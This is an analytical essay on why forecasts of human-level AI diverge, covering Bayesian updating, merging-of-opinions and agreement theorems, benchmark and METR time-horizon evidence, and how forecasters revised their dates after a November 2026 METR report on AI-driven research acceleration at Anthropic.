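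If the audit supported Ana, Ben would have to double his odds too, from 1 to 9 up to 2 to 9, which is 18%. The difference between them would then be 48 points, up from 40 at the start. Percentage points are misleading here, because both would have doubled their odds, and Ana's would still be nine times Ben's, as they were before the exam. Ten independent results of that kind would take Ana from 50% to 99.9% and Ben from 10% to 99%. In the version without the audit, Ana's odds went from nine times Ben's to eighteen times, so the gap widened in both odds and percentage points.

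Jern and colleagues study a stricter case, in which the same evidence moves two people's beliefs in opposite directions. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob walk past an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice believes Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob believes Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* gives the exact condition for this, which is that the likelihood ratio is above 1 for the person who already thought the claim more probable and below 1 for the other. Ana and Ben narrowly miss this condition because Ben's ratio is exactly 1.

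Two people can't update in opposite directions on the same evidence if they agree on how probable it is under each hypothesis and differ only in their priors. The evidence must also depend on an additional factor, such as who is playing white. To check whether opposite updates require carefully chosen numbers, Jern and colleagues simulated pairs of reasoners with randomly generated probabilities. When the evidence depended on a suitable additional factor, between 5% and 12% of the pairs diverged.

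They then reconsidered a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side came away more convinced of its original view. Psychologists have often cited this as a clear case of irrationality. But participants would have had a reason to discount the study that went against them if they thought that researchers tend to find what they expect and that most experts disagreed with them. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment cannot rule out this reasoning.

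In their own experiment, Jern and colleagues tried to control what people assumed. They asked 417 people online to diagnose an invented patient from a chart of how common four diseases were, and then to reconsider after seeing two contradictory test results. For one group, one result pointed to a common disease that fitted the initial diagnosis and the other to a rare disease that did not. The result pointing to the rare disease was more likely to be wrong, so this group should have become more confident in the initial diagnosis. Among participants who also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of this group did, compared with 22% of a control group whose results should have cancelled out. Among participants who were not asked to choose, the most common response in the first group was to become less confident. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support" for their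 account, which is fair, because people took some notice of what the evidence implied but many still got it wrong.

Two rational forecasters can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same news, but neither can count every possible piece of news as support for her view. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, emphasises that under the standard theory a person's present opinion must match her estimate of her future rational opinion. Ana's figures satisfy this. Before the exam, she sees a 60% chance of a pass, which would raise her confidence to 67%, and a 40% chance of a failure, which would lower it to 25%. The average, weighted by those chances, is the 50% she started with.

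This gives a fair way to judge the complaint that each side treats all news about AI as confirmation. It is not enough to show that one side was encouraged by a new model and the other was not. The critic has to show that the same people would have been encouraged, or at least unmoved, whatever the model had done. Someone who can already predict that next year will leave him more convinced than he is today is also breaking the rule, since he should become more convinced now. In Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, real opinions often do drift in predictable directions, and the standard models do not explain it. (Dorst's own view is that even predictable polarisation can be rational, but he has to give up some standard assumptions to defend it.)

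### When opinions have to merge

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under certain conditions, people who start with different opinions should expect shared evidence to bring them together. In Nielsen and Stewart's statement of the theorem, two people see the same growing body of evidence, which eventually settles every question they have opinions about, and both update by Bayes' rule. The theorem also requires *absolute continuity*, which here means that Maya gives zero probability to everything to which Oskar gives zero. Maya must then be certain that their opinions will merge, in the sense that the largest difference between their probabilities, across all events, will shrink towards zero. If Oskar also gives zero probability to everything to which Maya gives zero, he must be certain of this too.

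Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement about which events are possible. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates the theorem with two people who disagree about a coin's bias. As they watch more and more flips, both learn the bias, and their starting opinions stop mattering.

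Absolute continuity can fail even when two people both give some chance to every finite run of heads and tails. Suppose one is certain that the coin is exactly fair and the other spreads her opinion evenly over every possible bias. The first is certain that the share of heads will settle at exactly one half in the long run, while the second gives that outcome zero probability. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for opinions to merge. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require people to satisfy it, and they prove that under a weaker condition a person is certain only that she and the other will end up either in agreement or polarised.

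The condition has a one-sided effect on the dispute over human-level AI. Suppose that a sceptic is certain it will never come, and a forecaster gives "never" 20%. The sceptic can expect the forecaster to end up agreeing with him, because she already gives his view some probability and each year without human-level AI raises it. The forecaster can't expect the same of the sceptic, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds and his odds on arrival are zero, so no early sign would change them. Someone certain that human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2035 would likewise stay certain until that year was over.

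Maya and Oskar satisfy the condition, since both give some chance to every future year and neither gives any to "never". The theorem therefore implies that each should be certain they will eventually agree. But until human-level AI arrives, Maya keeps giving it a 20% chance for the coming year and Oskar 3%. They agree only once it has arrived, when there is nothing left to forecast. They cannot learn from repeated outcomes, as they could when estimating a coin's bias, because the first arrival of human-level AI is a single event.

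*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out that, on the usual Bayesian reading, the theorem describes only what a forecaster believes will happen to the two sets of forecasts, even where it applies. The theorem also doesn't specify when the forecasts will agree. Knowing that two forecasters would agree after an unlimited number of observations doesn't help a government decide this year how to prepare for AI.

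Test scores, prices and other evidence about AI come in long series, whereas human-level AI arrives only once. But even a long series may not settle a disagreement about when it will arrive, because people disagree about what the series means. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) considers results which show that opinions about an underlying fact eventually merge if people know how probable each signal is under each possible answer. It shows that agreement can fail when people are even slightly uncertain about those probabilities. From a long enough series of exams, Ana and Ben would learn exactly what share of exams AI systems pass, but not whether a pass rate of 70% means that human-level AI is near. If they began with different views about that, they could keep them forever.

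### Learning from each other's forecasts

People can also learn from one another's opinions. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The theorem holds even if they have seen quite different evidence.

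Aumann illustrates it with two people who initially consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and now gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had made an unknown number of tosses, one announcement might not be enough, because three heads in four tosses also lead to a probability of 2/3. But if they kept announcing their revised probabilities, they would end up with the same one.

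The proof is short. In every situation that the common knowledge leaves open, the first person gives the event the same probability, say *q*, whatever her private evidence. Her probability given only the common knowledge is an average of these, so it is also *q*. The same argument applies to the second person and his number. The two people have the same prior, so their probabilities given only the common knowledge are equal, and *q* must equal his number.

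Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's example, one person's probability is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's number. They can continue to disagree because one of them is unsure whether the other knows his number.

Tyler Cowen and the economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, explain that the result is so strong because someone's opinion summarizes everything she knows. Learning that opinion can therefore eliminate any disagreement that comes from having different information. They add that the theorem needs many strong assumptions. Forecasters of human-level AI fail to meet at least three of them.

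Forecasters are often predicting different events, as the 56-year gap between the answers to two survey questions shows. They also don't always believe one another. Aumann says that two people's probabilities become common knowledge if they share them and trust each other, but a sceptic who thinks that company heads choose their dates to please investors won't treat those dates as honest summaries of what they know. Sarma and colleagues also found differences between people with the same data, which suggests that forecasters don't share a prior.

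Aumann himself had doubts about shared priors. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann remarked that people who respect each other's opinions nevertheless "disagree heartily". He thought this might be evidence against Harsanyi, though not conclusive, because each person might suspect the other of some systematic bias. Well-informed people who differ by decades about when human-level AI will arrive may likewise have different priors or suspect each other of bias, and the difference in their dates does not show which explanation is correct. Whether either should defer to the other depends partly on who has the better track record.

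Sarma and colleagues expect the disagreement to last until AGI "either arrives or demonstrably fails to materialize". The theorems give no reason to expect it to end sooner, but they don't rule that out. Human-level AI can arrive only once, and forecasters may never share a prior. But before they know whether an early sign will appear, they can write down how probable it would be if human-level AI were near and how probable if it were far away. Had Ana and Ben done this, they would have discovered their disagreement about the exam questions before the system passed, when neither had a result to defend.

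## What each kind of evidence can show about the date

Before Ana and Ben can say how probable an early sign would be if human-level AI were near, they have to decide what connects the sign with the date. An *auxiliary assumption* is a further premise needed to get from an observation to a conclusion. A nurse who reads 39°C and concludes that a child has a fever assumes that the thermometer works. Someone who expects human-level AI sooner because a model passed an exam assumes, among other things, that the exam tests abilities AI would need in ordinary work.

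Some of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on whether human-level AI will arrive within about five years, if one accepts the assumption that links that evidence to a date. The critics' second premise, that the evidence available beforehand does not distinguish early dates from late ones, is therefore too strong. But almost none of the evidence from those years helps in choosing between 2045 and 2065.

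### Test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, and models now quickly approach the maximum score on new ones. When Epoch AI released the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. In another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. By November the foundation had verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one.

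Such scores support an early date only if success on tests carries over to the rest of cognitive work. Sceptics reject this assumption because tests favour work that is easy to check. According to a 2025 catalogue of both sides' arguments by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, this bias may affect what models learn as well as how they are scored. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training process rewards the successful attempts. This works best where a computer can tell success from failure, as in mathematics and coding. So a model might improve very fast at tasks with checkable answers and hardly at all at decisions such as which research project to drop.

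Someone who holds this view would expect AI to reach top scores on FrontierMath quickly even if human-level AI were decades away, so the scores give her little reason to change her estimate of the date. They give more reason to someone who said in 2025 that AI would not manage research-level mathematics for decades.

Tests of work that is hard to check would separate the two views better. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which gives models long assignments in simulated workplaces. In one, the model must search about 2,000 files for the facts relevant to a private equity deal. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. But a low first score is weak evidence, since ARC-AGI-3 also began with one. If the best GDPx score were still around 12% at the end of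 2028, while models kept reaching the top of the scale on exams, the case for human-level AI arriving soon would be seriously weakened. If it passed 80% within a year or two, sceptics would lose much of their objection to benchmarks.

Figures from real work show AI agents completing more tasks, though their success varies by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the organisation METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

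### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, also produces the most quoted measure of AI progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) defined a model's *50% time horizon* as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

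METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that success varies a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

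In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. On the new collection, it found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On the old tasks, the doubling times had been 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, so much of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

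The tests also had few tasks left that models failed. METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the recent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

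If the horizon is now H₀ and keeps doubling every *d* months, it will reach the required horizon H in *d* × log₂(H/H₀) months. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| 10 working years | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |
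| 100 working years | Mid-2030 | Early 2034 |

Even the slowest combination in the table gives a date before 2035. People who expect human-level AI in 2050 or later have to think that the trend will break, or that no horizon on such tasks amounts to human-level ability. A somewhat slower doubling time wouldn't delay the date that much.

The AI Futures Project takes the second possibility seriously, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes it calling METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The project forecasts an *Automated Coder*, AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people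 strongly disagree about whether the trend bends upward.

A small bend in the curve makes a large difference to the date. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. The waits of 3.6, 3.24, 2.92 months and so on add up to 36 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon in late 2029. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve of that kind. METR doesn't try to fit a curve that levels off, because growth hasn't slowed and because tiny differences in the early data would give very different ceilings. Those are sensible reasons to leave such a curve off the chart, but they also mean that the data so far can't show whether growth will level off.

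In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate what an Automated Coder needs, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts, because all three estimates go into the same model. The three forecasters' own median dates ran from November 2027 to January 2030, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible, but the dates by which they were 90% confident the milestone would be reached were 2030, 2050 and 2070. People who work together and share a model may therefore agree fairly closely about the near future and still differ by forty years about how late the milestone might come.

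Time horizon results have already counted against one early view. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 fell far short of that. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, noted that its horizon at an 80% success rate was only 25 minutes, whereas the upward-bending curve in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* reached 4 hours by the end of the year. According to the figures in Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, models reached 4 hours in early 2026, only months later than the curve predicted, though Naam also argues that horizons on real work are far shorter. A horizon of several months on open-ended work marked by people would count equally against the late view, because METR has found that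 AI does substantially worse when METR judges the work as a whole than when a program marks it.

### Money and jobs

Revenue, productivity and employment show what AI does outside a test. To connect them to a date, one has to make an assumption about *diffusion*, meaning how quickly businesses adopt a technology and reorganise around it. In one slow case described by the economist Paul David, American factories had electric motors from the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around the motors.

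If AI spreads like that, weak effects this year don't rule out human-level AI next year. Productivity may even fall at first, while firms spend time reorganising. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

The employment figures are ambiguous even about AI's present effect on jobs. Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible.

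Revenue arrives sooner than productivity gains, and it has grown very fast. The writer Benjamin Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. If it tripled every year, it would exceed the world economy's present output, about $110 trillion, in under seven years. Believers in early dates can say that only something like AGI could earn so much. Sceptics can reply that growth will slow long before then, as it does for every successful company, and that useful tools can earn a great deal without being general. The revenue so far fits both accounts, but several more years of tripling would fit the sceptics' account much less well. A plateau would count against predictions that rely on the trend.

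Investment is also evidence, since people usually think before spending money. Sarma and colleagues note that four technology firms were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, while Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. They caution that the biggest spenders often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. They add that a firm that thinks AGI unlikely might still spend heavily because the loss would be too great if a rival got there first.

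Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to transform or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. Both sources are biased in predictable ways. Market indicators tend to lag behind what AI can do, and people in the industry have products to sell.

### Computing power and research effort

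Researchers also estimate the date from the inputs to AI. In her 2020 report Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power needed to train a human-level system with estimates for the brain, and estimated when someone could afford that much computing power. Her median was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues say analyses with updated figures put the central date around 2030.

The auxiliary assumption here is that enough computing power, with the methods available by then, produces human-level AI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejects it for recent language models, which he says lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. People who reject the assumption don't always expect a very late date. In 2024 LeCun expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer.

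Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, but how much this affects the predicted date depends on how fast AI developers' computing power grows. The amount used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the predicted date by only about four years. If growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year, the same error would move it by about twenty years.

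Computing power can't keep growing at the present rate indefinitely. BlueDot suggests that a trillion-dollar cluster of computers, possible by around 2030, is probably close to the most the American economy could sustain. If AGI has not arrived by then, its probability per year should start to fall. A forecaster who expects AGI soon because of growing computing power should therefore push her forecast back much further if 2030 passes without it than Maya would with her constant 20% a year. The forecaster could still expect AGI eventually, but she would have less reason to expect it in any particular decade. This is one reason the evidence is so little help in choosing between 2045 and 2065.

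AI might keep progress going by doing the research itself. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Sarma and colleagues review, includes this feedback, and its results depend mostly on how quickly AI can replace human researchers. METR tried to measure that in July 2026 with the *expenditure horizon*, the budget below which AI makes research progress more cheaply than people do. Its test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

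The result counted against the view that AI was already replacing researchers that summer, but companies have released stronger models since. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in a later study inside Anthropic, attributed most of a recent near-doubling in the company's pace to AI. If expenditure horizons rose into the millions of dollars and the pace of research did not change, the feedback would be weaker than the early view requires.

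### Past forecasts and past technologies

A forecaster can also set aside the details of AI and ask how often similar things have happened before. That frequency is a *base rate*, and it depends on the *comparison class*, the group of cases she counts as similar.

Past forecasts of AGI are one kind of evidence. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found in 2015 that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the forecast. The data are limited, but this pattern fits today's moderate forecasts better than the earliest ones, though sceptics often use it against early dates. The LEAP experts' median of 2050 is 24 years away and the superforecasters' 2047 is 21, while Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two or three years. If people just pick a date about twenty years off when they don't know, the experts' median gives little support for 2050.

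Technical trends are a second kind of evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, the number of components on a computer chip doubled at a regular pace for more than fifty years. Airliners also became faster for decades, but today's fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Whether someone expects METR's line to continue or flatten will depend on whether they compare AI with chips or with airliners.

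A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice can matter. If something has not happened in *n* attempts and we know nothing else about its frequency, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening on the next attempt. The chance that it does not happen in the next *m* attempts is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which falls to one half when *m* is n + 1.

A forecaster who counts each year since 1956, when the founders of AI research held their first workshop, has 70 failures and a median date of 2097. A second, who counts only from 2012, when current methods began to win image-recognition contests, has 14 failures and a median of 2041. A third might count research effort instead of years. If effort doubles every five years, total effort to date also doubles about every five years, and her median is around 2031. All three forecasters use the same rule and agree that human-level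 AI has not arrived.

No observation can show which of these reference classes is right, but a forecaster can test her choice by using it to predict events that would come before human-level AI. For example, if she thinks AI resembles airliners, she can predict when the time horizon will stop doubling.

### Blaming the assumption

In the early twentieth century, the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. The philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the point beyond physics, and philosophers now call it the *Duhem–Quine thesis*. Suppose a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A together imply an observation O. If O doesn't happen, it follows only that H and A are not both true, so someone determined to keep H can always give up A.

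Someone who expects human-level AI soon can blame a failed prediction on the test only to the extent that they already doubted the test. Suppose Carl is 50% confident that human-level AI is near and 90% confident that a certain test measures the right abilities, and he treats the two as independent. He is certain that next year's best model will pass if both are true, and he gives it a 50% chance otherwise. If the model fails, then by Bayes' rule his confidence that human-level AI is near should fall from 50% to 9%, while his confidence in the test should fall only from 90% to 82%. If he had started with only 50% confidence in the test, both figures would fall to 33%.

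A changed assumption can also turn out to be correct. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers had found all the planets. He calculated where another planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later tried the same explanation for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found the planet he proposed, and the error turned out to be in Newton's laws. Both proposals were reasonable because astronomers could test each one by looking for the planet. If Le Verrier had added that the second planet was invisible, he would only have been protecting his view.

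Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects an Automated Coder early, has made this kind of repair. A METR study published in February 2026 found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. Kokotajlo nevertheless put the true figure at 2 in August, and treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. METR suspected its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo also drew on a survey in which Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, though he thinks they probably overestimate.

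The extra assumption changes his forecast by about two years in the simple version of his method, where the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Starting from 2, that takes log₂(19/1), or about 4.2 doublings, and gives May 2028. Starting from 1.04, it takes about 8.9 doublings and gives spring 2030. But the assumption also leads to new predictions that the speed-up should be about 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June 2027. If a study that included every programmer at a company, willing or not, then found a speed-up of 1.3, Kokotajlo could no longer attribute the low figure to which programmers volunteered.

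In the summer of 2026, AI companies announced a series of mathematical results. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender replied in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'superintelligence' getting closer?", 2026) that the results were less novel than they appeared. They were criticising the companies' publicity, but a sceptic about early dates can use the same reply by adding the assumption that solving a hard problem is a sign of human-level AI only if the solution is original.

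He may well be right about that, and about a particular proof. Whether the assumption is a reasonable repair depends on what he does next. He could make a prediction that might turn out to be false, for example that over the following year, mathematicians who are not told who wrote each proof will rate AI proofs as less original than human ones. If he instead examines each new proof after it appears, finds it unoriginal, and never describes one that would change his mind, he is only protecting his view.

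Under the Duhem–Quine thesis, both sides can blame a single failed prediction on a background assumption instead of their main view. This defence becomes less plausible as failures accumulate, which can happen sooner for a side that makes near-term predictions. Kokotajlo's forecast includes figures that researchers can check within months. A sceptic who says only that human-level AI is far away can't be tested that soon. To take a comparable risk of being proved wrong, he has to name something that AI will still be unable to do next year.

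## How the same evidence was read in November 2026

In November 2026, people with very different expectations about AI read the same report. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic finding out how fast the company's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI itself. Within days, some forecasters had brought their dates forward by up to three years. Others barely changed theirs, and some sceptics said the report left out too much to persuade anyone. The case is a good test of the critics' second premise because one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published figures in August that show how unlikely he thought such a result was.

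### What METR found

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The subject matters for predicting when human-level AI will arrive because AI that speeds up AI research brings the next model sooner, so forecasts based on the old pace will be too late. According to METR's account, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

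The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, most of METR's team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

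METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff had given them with little thought and one employee's gain is not the whole company's.

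The figure of 1.9 may be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison. It may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the index had at times grown more slowly than AI's effects on real work. METR found no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the study and was not confident.

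The result also depends on which models one counts. Anthropic had earlier published an acceleration of 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz grants that one can argue from public models alone that the pace changed only once, in a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. The scores that count most against this reading come from models that outsiders cannot test.

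### From an acceleration to a date

The AI Futures Project's forecasters revised their dates five days later. They were forecasting when AI could replace an AI company's best human researchers, a milestone called Superhuman AI Researcher. Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

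They first separated AI's contribution from everything else. If Anthropic is moving about twice as fast, and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. (There is more than one way to divide an acceleration between its causes, but 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9 is 1.72, and 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74.) Making each employee 1.7 times as productive would have a much smaller effect, because progress also depends on computing power and each gain tends to take more effort than the last.

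They then compared the 1.7 with their own forecasts, which were less than three months old. Kokotajlo expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, but even his version of their model gave under a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The speed-up was also five months ahead of the group's scenario *AI 2027*.

To get a date, the forecasters ran their model many times with different values for the unknown quantities. Each run produces a history of speed-ups and a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher. They kept only the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, and the median date in those runs was February 2027. In most of them, the speed-up climbs steeply to 1.7. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which makes the climb gentler, the dates moved later. They checked the result against several simpler extrapolations.

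| What the forecasters extended into the future | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
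| The full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

These dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on figures from one company, so a single error in Anthropic's data could shift several of them. Throwing out the runs that don't fit is also a risky way to correct a model. It assumes that the model's unusual settings are right, when the model may instead be badly built or the measurement too high. The forecasters looked for faults in the model but could not reach strong conclusions. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, then crediting AI with 80% of the increase gives a speed-up of only 1.24. That would have surprised few people. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

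In the median case among the surviving runs, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026, which people inside AI companies can judge. OpenAI staff still thought they were better than their models at choosing promising directions, and mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One of them doubted that this advantage would last long. Anthropic's unreleased models may have better taste than OpenAI's, but the public has no way to compare them.

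Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revised his views strongly towards shorter timelines, provided METR's report is taken at face value. He revised them only moderately towards an *intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating after AI has taken over AI research, until it produces superintelligence. Someone could consistently expect short timelines and still doubt an intelligence explosion, because AI might soon do all of a company's research while each improvement becomes harder to make than the one before.

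### Readers who had already expected it

Mowshowitz accepted METR's findings but hardly changed his forecast, because he had already made his major changes. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In a later post, he asked people who were shocked what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic.

His question is fair, since anyone who could foresee in October that the report would shorten her timeline should have shortened it then. Bayes' rule also limits how much an expected result can change anyone's beliefs. If a person gave an observation probability *p* beforehand, seeing it can multiply her probability for any claim by at most 1/*p*. If Mowshowitz had given an acceleration of this size a 70% chance, seeing it could multiply his probability for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 by at most 1.43, while someone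 who had given it a 4% chance could multiply hers by up to 25.

So a small revision isn't necessarily a stubborn one, but it is harder to verify. Kokotajlo's 4% comes from a forecast he published in August, whereas anybody can say afterwards that they saw something coming. Mowshowitz's remaining caution counts in his favour, since he didn't use the report to make bolder predictions than the people it had surprised. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that others were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

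### OpenAI's smaller increase

On 18 November, eight days after the AI Futures Project's revision, OpenAI published a study of how AI was affecting its research. Mother Jones judged the study's data richer than METR's and its conclusion much more modest. On OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% higher than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year for the period since late 2024.

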